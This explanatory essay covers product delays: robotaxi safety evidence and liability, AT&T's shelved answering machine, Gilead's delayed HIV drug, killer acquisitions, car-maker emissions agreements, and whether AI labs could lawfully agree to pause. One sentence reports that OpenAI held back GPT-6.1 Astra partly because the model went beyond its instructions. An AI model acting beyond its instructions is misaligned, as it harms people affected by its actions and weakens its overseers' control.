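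Tesla does not seem to be short of cars. In Texas it had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, by late November, while riders had recorded seeing only 518, according to Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*. The riders' count is bound to miss some. Tesla has also said that private buyers might receive Cybercabs before the end of 2026, but Dow (2026) objected, in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, that buyers would not be able to use them yet.

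### Three things "not ready" can mean

When a company calls a product "not ready", it may mean that the product fails too often, that the company cannot supply enough of it, or that nobody can yet show it is safe enough. These problems have different remedies, and a company can solve one and still have the others.

If a product fails too often, only better engineering will help. With driverless cars, more vehicles or looser permits would just lead to more crashes. Fortune (2025) reported that volunteers who track Tesla's driver-assistance software found in mid-2025 that a driver had to take over about every 340 miles to prevent something serious. The volunteers are not a random sample of drivers, but even if the true distance were ten times as long, a taxi driving 150 miles a day would need a human to take over about every three weeks.

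Companies can fix a supply shortage by spending money, but some shortages take longer to fix than others. OpenAI expected to add tens of thousands of chips in a week. Waymo reportedly wants to expand its fleet from 4,000 cars to 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, and it also needs depots, maps and staff in each new city. Its remote workers helped its cars about four times per 100 rides in California last summer. Since that help grows with the miles driven, a fleet five times as large would need roughly five times as much help.

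The rarer a harm is, the longer it takes to prove that a technology reduces it. Road crashes kill roughly 1.1 Americans per 100 million miles driven. If driverless cars were just as deadly, the chance that they would cover *m* miles without a death would be *e*<sup>−*rm*</sup>, where *r* is the death rate per mile. That chance falls to 5% at about 272 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that it was safer than human drivers. One death, whoever caused it, would raise the distance to about 430 million miles. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to draw a conclusion about deaths.

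No company could collect those miles before release, because they have to be driven on public roads. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles, most of them in testing. Somebody therefore has to decide how much evidence is enough to start, and there is no formula for that. Waymo decides by completing a safety case, a structured argument that its system poses no unreasonable risk, before each new version goes on the road. The company sets the criteria itself. Its crash statistics later provide a check on whether the argument was right.

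Regulators can demand more evidence than the company does, but waiting for it can do harm. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a strong argument for a company that knows its cars are safer, but it is little help to one that has driven a million miles, as Cruise had, because that company does not know whether its cars are safer. Officials may also require safer cars than RAND's reasoning would, since the public tends to hold self-driving cars to a stricter standard than human drivers.

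### Who gets hurt, and who pays

Companies release chatbots that they know will make mistakes. When a chatbot invents a fact, the user who asked is the person most likely to suffer, but can often check the answer before relying on it. The company seldom faces consequences for the error and can improve the model later.

A driverless car can injure a pedestrian who never agreed to use it. The car acts too fast for anyone to check its decision first, and a later update can't undo the injury. With no human driver to blame, the victim's claim goes to the company, which may also lose its permits. A robotaxi company therefore bears much more of the harm from its product than a chatbot company does, so it has more to gain by waiting, like the firm in the earlier worked example that bore more of the harm.

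Tesla could sell its driver-assistance system to ordinary drivers years before it could run a taxi without anyone in the front seat, because the system requires a person to watch the road, correct mistakes and usually take the blame when something goes wrong. Tesla can still be held partly liable. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered it to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash in 2019, although the jury put most of the fault on the driver.

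AI agents that send messages and spend money resemble driverless cars more than chatbots, because their mistakes can hurt people who never chose to use them. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model went beyond its instructions. But while someone hit by a robotaxi can identify the company from the name on the car, people harmed by an agent may not know which model was responsible, or that a model was involved at all.

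## Products held back in other industries: telephones, medicines and cars

An AI company that holds back a model usually has weeks or months before someone else offers an equivalent. Telephone, drug and car companies have kept products or improvements from the public for years because a monopoly, a patent or an agreement among rivals stopped anyone else from supplying them.

### AT&T and the answering machine

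For much of the twentieth century AT&T ran most of the American telephone system and did its research at Bell Labs. According to *Bell Labs and Centralized Innovation* in Communications of the ACM, the Bell Labs engineer Clarence Hickman had built an answering machine about six feet tall by early 1935. It could record callers' messages on magnetic tape, but few people knew about it.

Magnetic recording predated Hickman's work at Bell Labs. The telegraphone, a Danish machine from around 1900, was the world's first answering machine, according to Smithsonian Magazine. In a 1978 letter published by Brady (1999) in *Clarence Hickman #2*, Hickman recalled that his first job at Bell Labs was to work on an existing recorder. According to Recording History's *AT&T's Response*, the engineers liked magnetic recording because users could erase a message and record over it, and they eventually built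 a fairly small answering machine.

Soon after Hickman demonstrated his invention, AT&T ordered Bell Labs to stop all research on magnetic storage. Few people knew of the work until the 1990s, when the historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook in the company's archives. Clark, quoted in Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, concluded that AT&T "refused to develop magnetic recording for consumer use" and discouraged others from developing it.

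In Clark's account, the managers were afraid that people would use the telephone less if the other person might be recording the call. Businesspeople might worry that a recording could be used to dispute a contract, and others would avoid private subjects. AT&T was trying to protect its main product, but the managers were probably wrong about the threat. People went on making calls after answering machines became common, and a long-distance call answered by a machine earns money that an unanswered call does not. A company with competitors might have discovered this mistake when one of them started selling the machines.

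Estimates of the delay differ because they measure different things. The 60 years in Gizmodo's headline is roughly how long the research stayed hidden. Communications of the ACM counts almost 50 years from Hickman's invention to the 1980s, when answering machines first sold widely. But Americans got magnetic tape much sooner, through imports of German technology after the Second World War, so AT&T could not keep tape recorders off the market for much more than a decade.

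AT&T could keep recorders off the telephone network for longer, because it did not let customers connect other companies' equipment. The Federal Communications Commission overturned that ban in its Carterfone decision of 1968, 33 years after Hickman's machine. AT&T's control best explains the delay until then, although few households could have afforded a six-foot recorder in 1935. The further delay until the 1980s had more to do with the machines' price and AT&T's continuing resistance to outside equipment.

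### Gilead's second HIV drug

Gilead Sciences, a Californian drug company, sells medicines based on tenofovir, a compound that stops HIV from reproducing. Its first version, TDF, helped save millions of lives but caused kidney and bone problems in a small percentage of patients. A second version, TAF, gets more tenofovir into the cells that need it, so patients can take a lower dose.

| Date | Event |
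|---|---|
| October 2001 | US regulators approve the first TDF drug |
| 2002 | Gilead begins comparing TAF with TDF in a 14-day trial with 30 patients |
| September 2003 | An internal memo plans a TAF launch in 2015 |
| October 2004 | Gilead stops developing TAF |
| 2010 | Gilead resumes development |
| November 2015 | US regulators approve the first TAF drug |
| 2017 | Gilead's TDF patent expires |
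| 2031 or later | Gilead's patents on the newer drugs expire |

Patients who sued Gilead say it delayed TAF to make its monopoly last longer. If TAF had come out early, it would have taken sales from TDF while both were under patent. By launching TAF shortly before cheap copies of TDF arrived, Gilead could move patients to a drug that nobody else was allowed to copy. Critics call this tactic product hopping.

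Internal documents support the accusation. A *New York Times* investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, found repeated mentions of a "patent extension strategy" in them. In 2003 executives worried that TAF would "ultimately cannibalize" the older drug's growing market. Company analysts calculated that, in the best case, launching TAF in 2015 would earn more than $1 billion a year in profit from 2018 to 2020.

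Gilead (2023) replied that these documents only explored hypothetical scenarios, which it never put into action. It said it stopped work in 2004 because TAF did not look different enough from TDF, whose long-term safety was already established, and because doctors and patients wanted combinations of drugs in a single pill. It said it resumed in 2010 because people with HIV were living longer, and older people are more prone to kidney and bone problems.

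Gilead's lawyers also argued that a company interested only in profit would have hurried. They cited a 2004 memo estimating that a launch in 2008 would add $1 billion in revenue over six years. That money would have come five to twelve years sooner than the profits from the 2015 plan, so both amounts need to be discounted to the same date. At 10% a year, the early launch's extra revenue was worth about $550 million in 2004, while profits of $1 billion a year for three years from 2018 were worth about $720 million. The early launch is worth more only at discount rates above roughly 13%. The comparison is inexact because one figure is revenue and the other is a best-case profit, but it does not show that hurrying was the obvious way to make money.

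The estimate in the 2004 memo also depended on TAF being better than TDF. Gilead told the California Supreme Court that because the trial had not shown this, TAF would have taken sales from the older drug without adding revenue. This is the replacement effect, so even Gilead's explanation partly depends on its monopoly, because a competitor with the right to sell TAF would have taken Gilead's sales rather than its own.

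The delay was probably between six and nine years. In 2002, one employee's timeline showed TAF going on sale in 2006, nine years before it was approved. After Gilead resumed work, it took five years to finish the trials and get approval. At that speed, it would have finished in late 2009 if it had never stopped.

The benefit that patients missed is harder to measure. TAF avoids the kidney and bone damage but can cause weight gain and raise cholesterol, and experts told the *Times* that TAF and TDF are about equally good for most people. Patients with weak bones or kidney disease had the most to gain from TAF. The benefit to Gilead is clearer, because in 2023 its TAF drug Descovy had a list price of $26,000 a year, while copies of the TDF drug it replaced cost less than $400. Stempel (2026) reported for Reuters that HIV drugs brought in 70% of the company's $29.4 billion revenue in 2025.

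### Can a company be liable for waiting?

About 24,000 patients sued in California's state courts, according to Justia's *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*. They argued that Gilead had been negligent in delaying a drug it knew to be safer than TDF, but did not claim that TDF itself was defective. In January 2024 an appeals court let the negligence claim continue, reasoning that a manufacturer's duty of care can go beyond selling products without defects. It dismissed a separate claim that Gilead had fraudulently concealed what it knew.

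On 3 August 2026 the California Supreme Court reversed the decision on negligence. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, Justice Groban (2026) wrote for the majority that drug makers owe users of a non-defective drug no duty of care when deciding "whether and when to commercialize an allegedly safer alternative drug". Six of the seven justices agreed on the result.

The majority's main reason was that Gilead could not have known in 2004 that TAF was safer. It had tested the drug on only 20 people for two weeks, and only about one in eight drugs that enter human trials wins approval. Gilead estimated that finishing the work would have cost about $100 million. TAF's chances of approval were probably better than average, though, because it delivers the same active compound as a drug that regulators had already approved.

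The majority also thought liability could cause new delays for patients. A company risks this kind of lawsuit only if it already sells a drug for the disease. It might therefore hold back its first drug until it had studied every alternative, or stop testing possible improvements so that no early result could be used against it.

Justice Kelli Evans dissented, arguing that a duty to act reasonably would not make a company liable whenever it waited. A company that had moved its researchers to a more urgent disease, for example, could explain that in court. She also thought patents removed the ordinary pressure to improve a product. Car buyers who want better brakes can go to another manufacturer, but patients who needed tenofovir could buy it only from Gilead. Her point about patents is the stronger answer to the majority's claim that companies already have enough reason to release safer drugs.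 However, a jury would still have to judge, years later, how promising a 30-person trial had looked.

The ruling may not protect a company that has finished a safer product but does not release it. Gibson Dunn, a law firm, notes in *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* that the reasoning depends heavily on how early Gilead stopped. The majority remarked that the patients were asking for more than a duty to sell a drug that was already developed and approved. It also left open whether manufacturers in other industries have a duty to release safer products. An AI company that kept selling a faulty model when it had a tested, safer replacement ready would therefore be in a different position from Gilead in 2004. But its customers would still have to overcome the majority's serious doubts about holding a company liable when the product it sold was not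 defective.

### Buying a rival's drug to end it

Gilead delayed its own drug, but a company can also buy a competing drug and stop its development. In the early 2000s Questcor had a US monopoly on a type of hormone drug through Acthar, which treats rare conditions including a form of epilepsy in babies. In 2013 it bought the US rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of protecting its monopoly. Questcor's new owner, Mallinckrodt, settled the case in 2017 by paying $100 million and agreeing to license Synacthen to another firm.

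Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, tried to measure how common such purchases are. They followed more than 16,000 drug projects at over 4,000 companies for about 25 years, including after projects were sold. They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same type of disease by the same biological mechanism. Then they compared what happened to projects after overlapping purchases and after other purchases.

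Overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely than non-overlapping ones to be developed further after the purchase, although both groups had developed at similar rates before it. The gap was concentrated where few competing drugs existed and the buyer's own patent had years left to run, as the replacement effect would predict. Buyers that ended projects mostly did so immediately, and there was no sign of the deliberate delay that Gilead's critics say occurred with TAF.

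If buyers who meant to end a project developed nothing, and all other buyers developed at the normal rate, a 23.4% shortfall in development would mean that 23.4% of overlapping purchases were killer acquisitions, or purchases meant to end a project. Overlapping purchases made up a little under a quarter of all acquisitions, so killer acquisitions were about 5.3% of the total, or about 46 a year. Other assumptions give up to 7.4%, or about 63 a year.

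Nobody can observe the motive directly, so the estimate depends on ruling out innocent explanations. The result also held for firms that had just one drug, so buyers keeping only the best of several does not fully explain it. Only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, which suggests that hiring the staff was not the main reason either. The prices are also suspicious, because deals involving overlapping drugs cluster just below the value at which companies must notify the FTC, while other deals do not.

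Killer acquisitions are therefore a small share of deals, but they affect drugs that would have competed directly with a strong existing product. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues do not conclude that banning them would clearly benefit society, because the hope of selling to a large company encourages some people to start new drug projects.

### The car makers' agreements

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing equipment to reduce air pollution, and that they had also agreed on when to install it. They shared their patents on this equipment without charge, so a company gained little by inventing a better device first.

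Events in California showed how much the agreement mattered. The car makers had told the state that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 California approved four devices from outside manufacturers, and under state law that approval made exhaust controls compulsory on 1966 models. The car makers then found that they could fit their own controls a year earlier than they had said. The technology did not change when the rival devices appeared, so it was not the reason for the original date.

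The companies settled in the autumn of 1969 without admitting anything or paying a fine. They promised not to restrict competition over pollution equipment and to license their existing patents for free. Since there was no trial, no court decided how much cleaner cars would have been without the agreement. The government alleged specific delays of about a year each, far shorter than the agreement lasted.

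Europe had a similar case about 50 years later. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue, and a car with a larger tank can clean more of its exhaust before the driver has to refill it. On 8 July 2021 the European Commission found that between 2009 and 2014 Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had agreed on tank sizes and refill distances. They had also shared an understanding of how much AdBlue a car would use. Each company then knew that the others would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required, though they had the technology.

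The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. This was the first time the Commission had found a cartel based on limiting technical development rather than on prices or market shares. The cars were already on sale, so the agreement did not delay any launch, but it kept an improvement from customers for about five years.

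### Why these delays lasted years

| Product or improvement | What kept substitutes away | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Answering machine | AT&T's control of the telephone network | 33 years, to the end of its ban on outside equipment |
| TAF | Gilead's patents | 6–9 years |
| Synacthen in the United States | Purchase of the rights | More than 3 years, to the settlement |
| American exhaust controls | An alleged agreement among car makers | About 1 year for each device |
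| Larger AdBlue tanks | An agreement among three German car groups | 5 years |

By comparison, Anthropic withheld a Mythos-class model from the public for nine weeks after announcing it, and OpenAI took 50 days to offer another Astra. Some of the firms in the table also had more reason to wait, because the new product threatened an old one. But the long delays were possible because customers could not go elsewhere.

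A patent gives the strongest protection because it stops even a rival that knows how to make the product. AI companies rely more on secrecy, which doesn't stop a rival from working out the same method. Z.ai, for example, did not need Anthropic's permission to train GLM-5.3. A drug patent covers only a compound, not a disease, so other companies sold different HIV drugs while Gilead waited.

No AI developer controls a network that its rivals must use, as AT&T did. Apple comes closer, because it decides what other companies' assistants can do on an iPhone. The owners of chips and data centres could also gain similar power over developers that rent from them.

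An agreement between companies is the easiest of these barriers to imagine in AI, because so few companies work at the frontier. It would also be the easiest for outsiders to undermine. California needed only a few independent device makers to bring the car companies' date forward by a year. If every leading American developer agreed to hold back, Chinese developers could probably offer an equivalent product within months, unless they joined the agreement or lost access to the chips they needed.

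### Could AI companies lawfully agree to slow down?

Anthropic and others have called for pacing, which raises the question of whether American competition law would let companies agree to it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against their harms. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the justification.

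A joint pause could fall into that forbidden group because, as Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, it would be an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A company that pauses alone runs little risk under Section 1 because it has made no agreement. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's six-week training delay both look safe for this reason.

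Between these extremes, the legal risk depends on how the arrangement is designed. Felstead discusses a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other companies, which pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but much greater if the companies sign a contract to do so. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with the same outside auditor. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

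Companies trust a pause more if it has firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, but these are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. Safety may not be an adequate defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. It held that the Sherman Act does not let competitors defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

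Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. The car cases are a reason for caution, because the American car makers also presented their cooperation as a way to fight smog, and the government said they used it to delay the remedy. An AI pause would differ if it delayed the source of the danger rather than the remedy. But a judge would have to trust the companies' account of which models were dangerous, and a pause could also delay useful products and better safeguards.

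Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on 18 September 2026, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. Their main evidence is that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported the proposals in Dario Amodei's essay on pacing on 12 September, the day he published it. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies asked governments to support a global slowdown.

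The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself, and according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they do not object to the companies asking for regulation. This weakens their use of the July statement, because it was addressed to governments. Publicly approving a proposal is also not the same as committing to carry it out. Since *Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court has required such complaints to include facts that suggest an actual agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. The subscribers may also struggle to show a loss, since OpenAI released a better and cheaper Astra two months later.

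Even a weak antitrust lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because a company that loses must pay three times the damage it caused. Felstead (2026) argued in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that legal uncertainty deters companies even from joint work that a court would probably allow. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already available to the public, perhaps for this reason.

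European law also distinguishes between sharing safety work and agreeing to hold back. In the AdBlue case, the Commission told the car makers that they could lawfully standardise the opening for filling the tank and discuss the quality of the liquid. The equivalent for AI would be common tests and shared accident reports, which carry much less legal risk than an agreement on release dates.

Existing American antitrust exceptions do not cover a pause. A law that protects joint research excludes agreements to restrict output, and another that protects companies sharing information about cyber threats has no provision for delaying products. Felstead suggests that Congress could extend the research law to pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

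The government could also give companies more certainty without a new law. The Justice Department can review a proposed agreement in advance and say whether it intends to object. The department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked for comments on possible new ones, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). Amodei wants the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least make them possible.

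Such guidance would reduce the risk of a federal case, but state attorneys general and customers could still sue. A law requiring every frontier developer to pause when a model crossed a set threshold would give much firmer protection, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring with each other.
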